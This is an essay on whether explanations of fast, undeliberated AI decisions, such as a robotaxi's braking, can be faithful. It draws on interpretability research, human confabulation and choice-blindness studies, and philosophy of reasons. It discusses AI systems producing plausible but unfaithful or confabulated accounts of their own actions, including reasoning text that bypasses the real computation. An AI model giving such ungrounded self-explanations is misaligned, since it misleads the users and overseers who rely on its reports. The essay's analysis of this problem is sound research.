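# Can explanations of fast, undeliberated AI decisions be faithful?

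## What is a fast decision, and what would make an explanation of it faithful?

An explanation of an AI system's action is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the action. The term comes from interpretability research, which tries to make trained neural networks understandable to people. It is harder to apply when the system acted quickly. Many systems that drive cars, move robots or answer questions go from input to output in a single run through a network, with no written reasoning in between. Because these systems recorded no reasons, any later explanation has to come from another source, and it may sound right without matching what happened inside the system.

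Suppose a driverless car is passing parked vehicles when something moves out from behind a van. Within a fraction of a second, the car's network outputs a braking command. The car stops hard, and the passenger asks why it braked. Such situations are ordinary for the industry. In an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, gave an object appearing from behind a parked car as an example of a moment when "milliseconds really matter".

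The function that turned the sensor data into a braking command is a policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard notation, in which a policy π assigns each state either one action, π(s) = a, or a probability distribution over actions, π(a|s). In the car, the state is roughly what the sensors report, and the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with constants fixed by training. A forward pass is one run through that chain, from input to output. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which vary from scene to scene. A fast decision is an action produced by one forward pass, or a fixed small number of them, with no written deliberation.

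Researchers have two basic tools for studying a forward pass. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect information in the activations, such as whether a pedestrian is in view. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the policy used it. A network can carry the colour of the van through all its layers and still brake exactly as it would for a van of another colour. In an intervention, the experimenter changes an input, a written reason or an activation to see whether the action changes.

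### Fast decisions in late 2026

Time pressure is the main reason these systems act without writing anything first. A language model needs a separate forward pass for each piece of text it produces. Alpamayo 1.5, a ten-billion-parameter driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plots a path, needs 717 milliseconds per decision on a single high-end graphics card. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about ten metres in that time. *FlashDrive* (2026) cut the delay to 151 milliseconds, or about two metres, but describes the result only as "substantially closer" to real-time use.

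The usual design pairs a fast controller with a slower language model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls models that combine vision and language "too slow for real-time control", and the company uses them in an advisory role. In the design described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions, and a language model interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road. Both feed a decoder that generates the car's path. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) says the onboard system processes decisions "within milliseconds".

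Waymo also runs a separate validation layer, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The company presents this as its answer to the black-box problem of pure end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as firms building such networks. This safeguard can establish that a plan was acceptable, but not why the policy proposed it. The lists of objects that Waymo's model produces alongside its learned internal representations help more, but an engineer who finds "pedestrian" on the list for the moment of braking still has to show that the braking depended on that entry.

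Robots divide the labour in much the same way. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with three layers: a slow one that interprets scenes and language, a policy that turns sensor data into joint positions 200 times a second, and a small network that keeps the robot balanced at 1,000 commands a second. In the company's earlier model, described in *Helix*, the language layer ran at 7 to 9 cycles a second, so the fast policy issued more than twenty commands for each update from above. According to Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google's model handles conversation and task planning, then passes the movements to a separate vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and outputs movements.

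So even when a car has a language model on board, words may have played no part in the braking. That depends on how the fast and slow parts connect, which varies a good deal between designs. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) points out that in DriveVLM, an earlier driving system, the two parts exchange only planned paths, and the fast part has no access to the slow part's internal state. In *SWIFT* (2026), by contrast, the fast part can read stored internal results of the slow part. *RAD-LAD* (2026) builds a model that always produces a usable path in a single forward pass and writes reasoning beforehand only when time permits, so the same car might brake with reasoning text one time and without it the next.

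### Four questions in "why did it brake?"

The passenger's question is really several, and they call for different evidence:

- Which inputs made the difference? An answer names part of what the car sensed: had this patch of the camera image been blank, the car would have kept going.
- What computation ran? Here the answer is about activations, and about how some of them led to others and finally to the brake command.
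- What consideration did the action answer to? This answer names a fact that counts in favour of braking, such as a child in the road. Such a fact is an operative reason if the action responded to it, even if the network never weighed it beforehand as a consulted reason.
- How did training produce the behaviour? An answer points to examples, rewards or corrections from before the car was ever on this street.

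Surveys of the field already distinguish some of these. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. An earlier survey by Milani and colleagues, which Saulières summarises, separates methods that find the influential features of a state from methods that trace behaviour to the learning process. Neither scheme has a separate category for the consideration an action responded to, although the passenger probably had that in mind.

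Any of the four questions can have a true answer when the others have none, or none worth giving. Suppose a faulty memory chip flips one bit and the brake output jumps to its maximum. Engineers can trace the computation to that bit. But no input made a difference, because the car would have braked on an empty road too. Nothing in the scene was a reason to brake, and the car did not learn to brake this way in training.

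Now suppose the car brakes for a patch of glare on wet asphalt, and that it doesn't brake when we blank out the patch. The question about inputs has a true answer, which is that the glare caused the braking. But the question about considerations has no true answer, because glare is no reason to stop. The exception would be if the network mistook the glare for an object, and that claim would need its own evidence. The quirk might also be left over from the random numbers that training started from, in which case no training example or reward explains it either.

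The pattern is different when a child is in the road and both the camera and the lidar detect the child. If we remove the child from only one sensor's data, the car still brakes based on the other's, so neither sensor's data was necessary by itself. But the car would have kept driving if no child had been there, so the braking did depend on the child. This can be true even if engineers never find a part of the network that could be labeled "child".

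Training can also be the only informative explanation. A policy might keep light pressure on the brake whatever the sensors detect, because it copied recordings of human drivers who did so, and then nothing in the present scene explains the pressure. Real training histories are more complicated. Waymo first trains large models, then distils them by training smaller models that fit in the car to reproduce what the large ones do. It also rewards and penalises the driving policy in simulation, and a separate evaluation system flags poor driving so that engineers can create better examples. An account of all this could accurately explain why the policy tends to brake early near parked vans without showing what it responded to on this occasion.

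Only the question about computation always has a true answer, because some computation always ran, but that answer may be far too long to read. For example, a correct printout of every operation in one forward pass of a ten-billion-parameter model would be useless to the passenger.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be plausible but wrong about what caused the system's decision. Suppose the passenger hears that the car braked because a child stepped out. A child did step out, but the policy may have responded instead to the brake lights of the car ahead, whose human driver had seen the child.

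*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the plausibility of an explanation of a language-processing model, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful if it comes from a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and is then attached to a model to comment on its decisions. The generator is trained to sound like a person who explains well, and nothing ensures that its output reflects what the model did. The paper also describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. This may be the worst case, because the judge believes the explanation gives the actual grounds for the prediction and acts on it.

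Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Explanations that help people make better decisions may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misstated what the model relied on.

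The phrase "reasoning process" in the definition is hard to apply to fast decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is, and report that the field has no standard answer. In the more recent *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by calling an explanation faithful if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning a simplified causal model that gets the important causes and their relations right. They had in mind chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, but their definition doesn't require deliberation and applies equally well to a forward pass. It also allows omissions, so a faithful account of the braking need not mention most of the arithmetic.

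Barez and colleagues break the definition into four requirements. Each stated step must be causally relevant, the conclusion must causally depend on the stated reasoning, the account must be complete, disclosing every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. Soundness seems out of place, because a faithful account of a bad decision has to report the bad reasoning. They concede that a model can reason incorrectly, yet they list all four requirements as jointly necessary. For the braking car, relevance, dependence and completeness are the requirements that matter. The paper's own driving example is about completeness and truth. A vision system registers a cyclist but classes the cyclist as a static sign, the written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead", and engineers set out to repair the wrong fault.

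No explanation short enough to use will meet such requirements perfectly. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation is an approximation, so it will differ from what the model does on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find such an input. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and over which range of inputs. An explanation of the car's braking might be faithful for pedestrians in daylight but not in glare, and it would still be useful as long as everyone knew where it failed.

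### Judging from outputs and testing by intervention

There are two ways to check an explanation. One is to see whether it fits the scene and what the system observably did. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call the property this checks behavioural faithfulness. The other is to change something and watch the result. They call what this establishes mechanistic faithfulness, though "interventional" describes the method more directly.

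Comparing outputs is easy and catches many bad explanations. An explanation that cites a red light when the light was green can be rejected without an experiment. But the comparison cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Foutter and colleagues note that a model may write perfectly consistent reasoning while it computes the action along a route that bypasses the text. Jacovi and Goldberg identify several assumptions underlying the literature, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. However, a policy that brakes for pedestrians and one that brakes when the car ahead does could agree throughout a test drive in which pedestrians appeared exactly when the car ahead braked. Someone who judged by that drive alone would give both policies the same explanation, which would be false for at least one of them.

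The basic test of whether an explanation is faithful is to change the stated reason and see whether the action changes, as it should if that reason is the real one. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a driving model that changes lanes when a fallen tree blocks the car's path, with an explanation that cites the tree. If the explanation is faithful, editing the tree out of the image should make the car stay in its lane. Barez and colleagues propose testing written reasoning directly by replacing a stated step with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.

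Only part of this is possible with the braking car. Its explanation comes after the action, so rewriting the explanation cannot affect the braking. The experimenter has to change what the explanation refers to, either by replaying the input scene without the child or by altering the activations that seem to represent the child.

Either result can be misread. If the car still brakes without the child, the explanation may be false, or it may be incomplete because a second cause, such as a red light, was also sufficient. If the car no longer brakes, the policy may have been responding to the child's shadow, which probably vanished from the image along with the child. A further replay that removes the child but keeps the shadow would test this. Changing things the explanation leaves out also helps. If repainting the van changes the braking, an explanation that mentions only the child is incomplete.

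### Rationalization and confabulation

A post-hoc rationalization justifies a decision after it has been made on other grounds. "Post hoc" alone is a weaker term. In the literature that Saulières surveys, a post-hoc explanation is one that a method generates after training, for a policy that nobody designed to be readable. Every explanation of a fast decision comes after the decision, but it can still be faithful, as an accident report can.

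Confabulation is a sincere but ungrounded answer given where "I don't know" would be correct. For people, "sincere" means that the speaker believes the answer. Whether language models have beliefs is contestable, so a model's answer counts as confabulated if the model produced it without information about the cause and without any aim to deceive. A confabulated answer can be true. Someone who has seen none of the data might correctly guess that the car braked for a pedestrian, but they would be right by luck, which is no reason to trust their next guess.

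A passenger in one of Waymo's newer cars is very close to this situation. The cars have a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) states that the assistant operates independently of the driving system and has no access to real-time driving data. A passenger can ask it why the car braked, but it has no data that could support an answer about that moment. Waymo's developers seem to have foreseen the general problem. In *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*, Jane Manchun Wong (2025) published instructions for an unreleased version of the assistant, found in the code of Waymo's app. If the data needed to answer a rider's question is missing, the assistant is instructed "Do not invent an answer" and told to say that it cannot access that detail.

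## How well do people explain choices they did not deliberate about?

People make many choices without weighing reasons first, and they can usually give a reason afterwards. For half a century, psychologists have tested such explanations by changing something that might influence a choice and checking whether the choice changes. The explanations are often wrong in systematic ways, but the best-known experiments make people seem to know less about their own choices than they do.

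### Identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the classic case. In what looked like a consumer survey, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked directly.

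Another of their studies comes closer to a fast decision, because people only had to name whatever came to mind. First, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the average frequency of related answers, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

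People also named causes that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched in quiet, but 55% of them said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories about behaviour that they share with those around them, rather than by observing the actual causes. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then consulted his memory only to check that the guests were not people he strongly disliked.

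If that is right, someone who missed the party could explain his enjoyment about as well as he can himself. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. Participants read a long file on a woman who wanted to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated her on four qualities and then said how each detail had influenced each rating. A second group estimated how such details would influence the ratings without seeing the file. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

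| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were accurate about what affected their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades ought to count, but the outsiders were just as accurate. On the other three ratings, readers were mostly wrong about the effects and still agreed closely with the outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which a person's report must be more accurate than the guess of someone who knows only the general situation. A voice assistant that only guessed why a car had braked would fail this test, even if it guessed correctly.

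### What counts as the right answer?

Nisbett and Wilson concede that some of their evidence can be interpreted in other ways. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted the effects no better than participants reported them. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report on, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. A reanalysis of the job-application data produced clear evidence that readers had some access to causes. The correlations are also fragile, because each seems to rest on only five averages, one per detail, and averages cannot show whether the people whom a detail influenced most also reported the most influence. Wilson later accepted that the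 1977 claims had gone too far.

It is also unclear what a correct answer from a shopper would have been. Nisbett and Wilson guess that people were following a shopping habit of holding off on the first items they see in favour of later ones. Suppose a shopper worked from left to right and kept the later pair whenever she saw no difference. Position then mattered only because it set the order, and she would be nearly right to deny that she chose a pair for being on the right. She would still be wrong if she said she chose it for its weave. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that sceptical readings of the experiment misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about.

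Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three shoppers who all say that they chose the brightest pair of stockings. To Sylvia, the right-hand pair looks brightest, perhaps because of its position, and she chooses it for that reason. Her explanation of the choice is true even though the pair is not actually brighter. Roberto chooses because of position and then gives a plausible cause instead, so he confabulates. Swati takes "why?" as a request to justify her choice, not to describe what caused it. Bortolotti thinks most of the real shoppers were like Roberto, but their answers alone are not enough to tell. Having shoppers rate the brightness of each pair before choosing would help, since only those like Sylvia should rate the right-hand pair higher.

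Sylvia chose her pair because she thought it was brighter, although no pair was brighter than the others. Her case resembles that of the car that brakes because its network has misclassified glare as an object.

### Reasons for the wrong face

The stocking study shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it influenced. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be right.

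An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of cards with photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card with the opposite face behind each visible card. After the participant pointed, the experimenter laid the cards down and slid across the hidden card with the rejected face, while a sleeve covered the chosen one. The participant picked up the card and immediately had to explain the choice.

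Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they reported only in interviews afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. Participants noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, and with the less similar pairs, they noticed no more than 27% at the time. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would have noticed such a swap. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice swaps choice blindness.

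Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so those features cannot have produced the choice. Other reasons fitted only the original face, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile. Raters who did not know which reasons followed a swap found those reasons as detailed, emotional and certain as the rest. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people confabulate about their real choices too.

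The experiment does not establish that, because the swap changes what people believe they chose, and their explanations follow that belief. The swap does not affect what led to the original choice, so it cannot test whether they would have described that correctly. On an ordinary trial, the smile that someone mentions really is on the face they chose, and it may well have attracted them. The experiment does show that the wording of an explanation reveals very little about whether it is true, which is Jacovi and Goldberg's point about plausible explanations.

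Political opinions matter more to people than choices between strangers' faces, so people might be more likely to notice when their opinions are switched. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) tested this before the second round of Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In the street, 56 people filled in a questionnaire on 12 issues, and an experimenter trained in magic switched it for a copy with some answers reversed. Participants noticed something wrong with 40% of the 131 reversed answers they had to justify. None suspected a trick, and they put the discrepancies down to their own mistakes. The more strongly they had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice.

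The online version was far larger, with 3,106 people finishing it, but it tested only whether they would correct their answers. They left 55% of the 4,848 altered answers uncorrected. This overstates how many alterations they missed, because the website moved every altered answer to just across the middle of the scale, where someone who had been close to neutral could reasonably accept it. People also reported less confidence in the altered answers, even in those they left uncorrected. Telling people that their views were closer to the candidate they opposed had no significant effect on how they intended to vote.

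### Noticing and saying nothing

People might also notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested for this by running the task on a computer and measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. They tested 64 people in two experiments and afterwards asked them to pick out the pairs the computer had swapped. In the first experiment, with colour photographs, participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. They later picked out about 83% of the swaps they had not reported, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps. Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people noticed about 65% of the swaps they did not report.

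Many of the silent participants assumed that they had pressed the wrong key, that the computer had made an error, or that the switches were part of the experiment. One said "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for the choice. Ten people in the first experiment never objected, and eight of them said they had made up reasons for the pictures on the screen. This was not confabulation, because they knew what they were doing, but it shows how easily people can produce reasons for a choice they know they did not make.

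The evidence was weaker for faces, which the original study used. In the second experiment, participants picked out only 29% of the unreported swaps. Their pupils widened even at swaps that they neither reported nor picked out later, which could mean that the brain registers a mismatch without the person being aware of it. The memory test is also limited because people may work out afterwards which pictures they could not have chosen.

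Estimates also depend on what researchers count. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found that 32 people in Singapore immediately reported 17% of the swaps, close to the original 13%. By the end of the session, 75% of the participants had reported at least one swap, though Taya and colleagues warn that some may have been guessing. The original figure is probably too low an estimate of how often people notice, but no single corrected figure would fit both hand-held portraits and photographs on a screen.

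People who miss a change may still remember their original answer. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic faces looked on a ten-point scale. They then shifted three of each person's ratings by three points and asked for reasons. Participants noticed about 40% of the changes. When later asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered number less than 3% of the time, and they recalled the original as often for altered faces as for the others. Unless they were rating the faces afresh instead of remembering, many had justified a number they could have corrected from memory.

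People also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect movement.

### Weak preferences and confident reports

Some choices are easier to misreport than others. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure how firmly people had chosen by recording their brains' electrical activity. Thirty participants saw a face and a spiral superimposed on a screen and freely chose which one to attend to. A computer worked out the choice from the brain signals. The screen then showed that choice or, on a quarter of trials, the opposite one, and participants reported what they had attended to and how sure they were.

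The reports matched the computer's reading 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% of the time after false feedback. After false feedback, confident reports matched less often than unconfident ones (46% versus 66%). People were most likely to go along with the false feedback, and most confident in these wrong reports, when the signal behind their choice had been weak and noisy.

The computer sometimes misread participants' choices, which complicates the result. In training trials, where the researchers knew the right answer, it was correct 78% of the time. When it misread a choice, the "false" feedback was actually true, and a participant who confidently agreed with it was counted as a confident confabulator. If the computer was wrong equally often in the main experiment, these errors could account for about half of the mismatches after false feedback. Rebouillat and colleagues checked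 their practice trials and found that the signal was no weaker when the computer had erred, so its errors probably do not explain the whole pattern. Their result also fits the Argentine finding that people are harder to mislead about opinions they hold strongly. Both studies suggest that people are easiest to mislead when their initial preference is weak.

### Catching a ball

In skilled movement, people can respond precisely to something without being able to say what it is. Reed, McLeod and Dienes found in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (2010) that people cannot report how they decide whether to run forwards or backwards to catch a ball. Most also cannot describe how the angle of their gaze changes during a catch, although they reach the ball by controlling that angle.

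A little geometry shows why the angle is useful. Suppose a ball is flying straight towards a catcher who is already standing in the right place, and ignore air resistance. Let T be the total flight time, v the ball's horizontal speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At time t the ball is at height ½gt(T − t) above eye level and at horizontal distance v(T − t). Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of the gaze angle α:

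tan α = gt / 2v

For a catcher in the right place, the tangent grows at a constant rate. Its growth speeds up if the ball is going to land behind the catcher and slows down if the ball is going to fall short. A catcher who runs so as to keep the growth steady will arrive in the right place without working out where the ball will land. The catcher's gaze keeps rising until the catch, even while the ball is coming down.

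A catcher has good reason to run back when the tangent speeds up, because this means the ball is going over the catcher's head. This reason guides the catcher's movements, but the catcher never thinks about it. An observer could discover it by measuring those movements, but probably not by interviewing the catcher.

### When people get it right

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain themselves accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and few other plausible causes could mislead them. If a stranger hits someone, the victim can correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. An observer could give the same explanation, so the victim's correct answer is not evidence that he has special access to his own mind.

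Some of the best evidence for accurate reports concerns the weights that professionals give to different kinds of information. In studies that Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed in 1971, clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores, and stockbrokers assessed shares from figures such as growth and earnings. Researchers then modelled each person's judgements as a weighted sum:

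judgement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a piece of information, such as a test score, and w are the weights that best reproduce the person's judgements. Researchers compared these weights with the ones the person claimed to use. Slovic and Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson thought it more striking that almost all the studies also found at least some agreement.

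Nisbett and Wilson attribute the agreement to training, since clinicians learn explicitly which scores should count for which diagnosis. They suggest testing this by also asking a stockbroker what weights a neighbouring stockbroker uses. If those weights predict the first broker's judgements as well as the weights he reports for himself, he has described the rules of the trade and has not shown that he knows how he made his own judgements. Nisbett and Wilson expected most of the apparent self-knowledge to disappear under this control, but they had no study that had used it.

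People do have some information that observers lack. They know their own history, so a man who has always hated being slapped on the back can explain a sudden dislike of someone who does it, even if the dislike puzzles others. They also often know what they were attending to. A driver who was looking in the mirror when she braked knows she was not reacting to a sign ahead, even if she cannot say what she reacted to.

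Speed by itself does not make people's explanations unreliable. Someone who jumps away from a barking dog can usually say why, because the real cause is the first one anyone would think of. Explanations are much less reliable when the cause was the order of the options, a word from an earlier task or the changing angle of a ball. They are also unreliable when the person had little preference, and in those cases confidence is a poor guide to whether the explanation is true.

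## Does a decision made without deliberation still have reasons?

Some philosophers think that a person acts for a reason only if they first recognise it as one. On this view, a catcher who runs back for a high ball without thinking about why is not acting for a reason. If these philosophers are right, a self-driving car that brakes after a single forward pass has no reason for braking, and any explanation that gives one is false.

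### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1949) gives the classic argument against such views in *The Concept of Mind*. He attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule and then carries it out. On this view, a chef has to recite the recipe before cooking, and a chess player has to run through the relevant rules and maxims before making a good move.

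Ryle's main objection is that considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. In his example, a hero swims out to save a drowning man. According to the legend, the hero must first think of a suitable moral principle. But it would have been silly to think of a cooking recipe instead, so he must also choose intelligently what to consider. By the same account, that requires thinking beforehand about how to choose. This earlier thinking would need still earlier thinking to guide it, and so on without end, so he could never start swimming.

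The same problem comes up when someone applies a principle. Principles are general and cannot mention every detail of a situation. A soldier who accepts everything Clausewitz wrote about strategy may still be a bad general, because he also needs to judge what the principles require in a particular situation. A further principle about how to apply principles would need applying too. Ryle concludes that someone who acts intelligently is doing "one thing and not two". The intelligence lies in how the person acts and doesn't have to come from an earlier act of thinking.

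Ryle's regress argument, however, assumes that whatever comes before an action must be intelligent in the same sense as the action. If a simple mechanism can fetch the right rule without needing intelligence itself, the regress stops there. Much of cognitive psychology explains thinking by such mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor admitted in 1975 that he was "in trouble" if Ryle was right to reject mechanistic answers. Fodor replied to Ryle at length, and Julia Tanney has argued that his replies fail. Even if Fodor was right, Ryle's argument still shows that intelligent action cannot always require intelligent deliberation beforehand, though it does not show that a network never consults anything before it acts.

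Later philosophers applied the regress argument to acting for reasons. People deliberate voluntarily and for reasons, such as having a hard choice and enough time to think it over. If acting for a reason always required deliberation, they would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. Requiring only that they could have deliberated raises a similar problem. So some processes must let people act for reasons without deliberating. There is no reason to think these processes operate only when someone is about to deliberate, and they could be at work in most of what people do. Deliberation then seems to be a tool that people use occasionally, for difficult problems.

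### The reason that made the difference

People often have several reasons for an action. Suppose a guest leaves a party at ten, when she wants to catch the last train and is also bored. Either reason would justify leaving, so how do we tell which one she left for?

*Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) explains Donald Davidson's influential 1963 answer. For Davidson, a reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, a man switches on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. He wanted to switch on the light and believed he was doing so, but he had no such attitude or belief about alerting anyone, so only switching on the light was intentional. Davidson adds that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. In his view, the reason they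 acted on is the one that caused the action.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* says that, in Davidson's view, only this explains how just one of our many reasons can be the reason we acted. "Just one" seems too strict, since the guest may have left because of both the train and the boredom. But Davidson's main point explains why a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Showing that the guest had a train to catch justifies her leaving, but it doesn't show that the train was any part of why she left.

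Davidson himself saw that a reason must cause an action in the right way for someone to have acted for that reason. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they would have justified, but he did not let go for that reason, or intentionally at all. It is hard to say what the right way is. One proposal is that the reason must keep guiding the movement while it is happening.

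Cars can have the climber's problem too. Suppose a child in a reflective jacket steps into the road at night. The jacket reflects the headlights into the camera and washes out the image, and the policy brakes the car, as it does for any washed-out image. The child was a reason to brake and also caused the braking, so a replay without the child would seem to confirm that the car braked for the child. But the car would also have braked for an empty jacket, and it would not have braked for a child in a dull coat.

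### Consulted and operative reasons

These arguments are easier to apply if we separate consulted reasons, which a person or system weighed before acting, from operative reasons, which the action actually responded to. In a good decision, the same reason is often both. A manager who compares two candidates' experience and hires the more experienced one because of it has consulted her operative reason. If she makes the same comparison but would have hired the taller candidate anyway, her operative reason was height, even though she consulted experience. The catcher responds to the quickening rise of the ball without consulting it, so it is only an operative reason. People who confabulate about a choice often name something they neither consulted nor responded to.

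Some argue that responding to a consideration is not enough for acting on it. They say the person must also recognise the consideration as a reason and be guided by that recognition, because otherwise the action would not properly be hers and we could not hold her answerable for it. This is a serious demand, but making it a condition on all action for reasons invites the regress again, because recognising a reason also seems to be something a person can do well or badly.

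*Agency and Normative Self-Governance* takes a position in between. It holds that a person can act for a reason without judging that it counts in favour of the action, if she can respond to what makes it count in favour. The essay acknowledges that this view requires a controversial theory in which facts about what counts in favour of what reduce to facts of some other kind.

### Can a trained policy have operative reasons?

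Ryle would probably have been reluctant to call a driving policy intelligent. He remarks that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but that we call only the people responsible for these performances intelligent. Someone who acts intelligently applies standards instead of merely meeting them, and so is ready to notice and correct lapses and to learn from other people's examples. A driving policy resembles the seal in that most of the correcting took place in training. If its parameters stay fixed once the car is on the road, the policy does not learn from its mistakes there.

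But Ryle also contrasts someone walking along a pavement by habit with a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who tests each step and stays ready for emergencies. A driving policy that keeps adjusting its path as a cyclist wobbles is somewhat like the mountaineer, so Ryle's standards do not clearly settle the question.

*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) distinguishes the reasons why something happened from the reasons for which someone acted. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping is a reason why they missed it, but they did not miss it for that reason. A robot's programming and environment are likewise reasons why it behaved as it did. A sceptic can use this distinction to argue that every true explanation of a policy gives only reasons why. The child's presence would then explain the braking only in the way that oversleeping explains the missed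 lecture.

Another test is whether a system can explain itself to others. *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom to argue that an AI system can count as a rational agent, despite the complexity of deep neural networks, if it can take part in giving and asking for reasons. A policy that outputs only steering and braking commands fails this test. A language model in the same car might pass, but if it has no access to the driving data, as in Waymo's cars, its skill in conversation is no evidence of why the car braked. The test may be a good one for deciding whom to argue with. It is less suited to finding out what an action responded to, because a catcher who cannot explain the run at all is still responding to the ball.

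Others are more willing to speak of an AI system's reasons. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well, and argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. The idea has some appeal for driving, because a policy that works well has to stop for children and not for shadows, so its actions must fit the facts that count for and against them. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) proposes asking whether there are good explanatory grounds for viewing a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. This makes the question partly empirical, because it depends on whether "it braked for the child" explains more than a description of pixels does.

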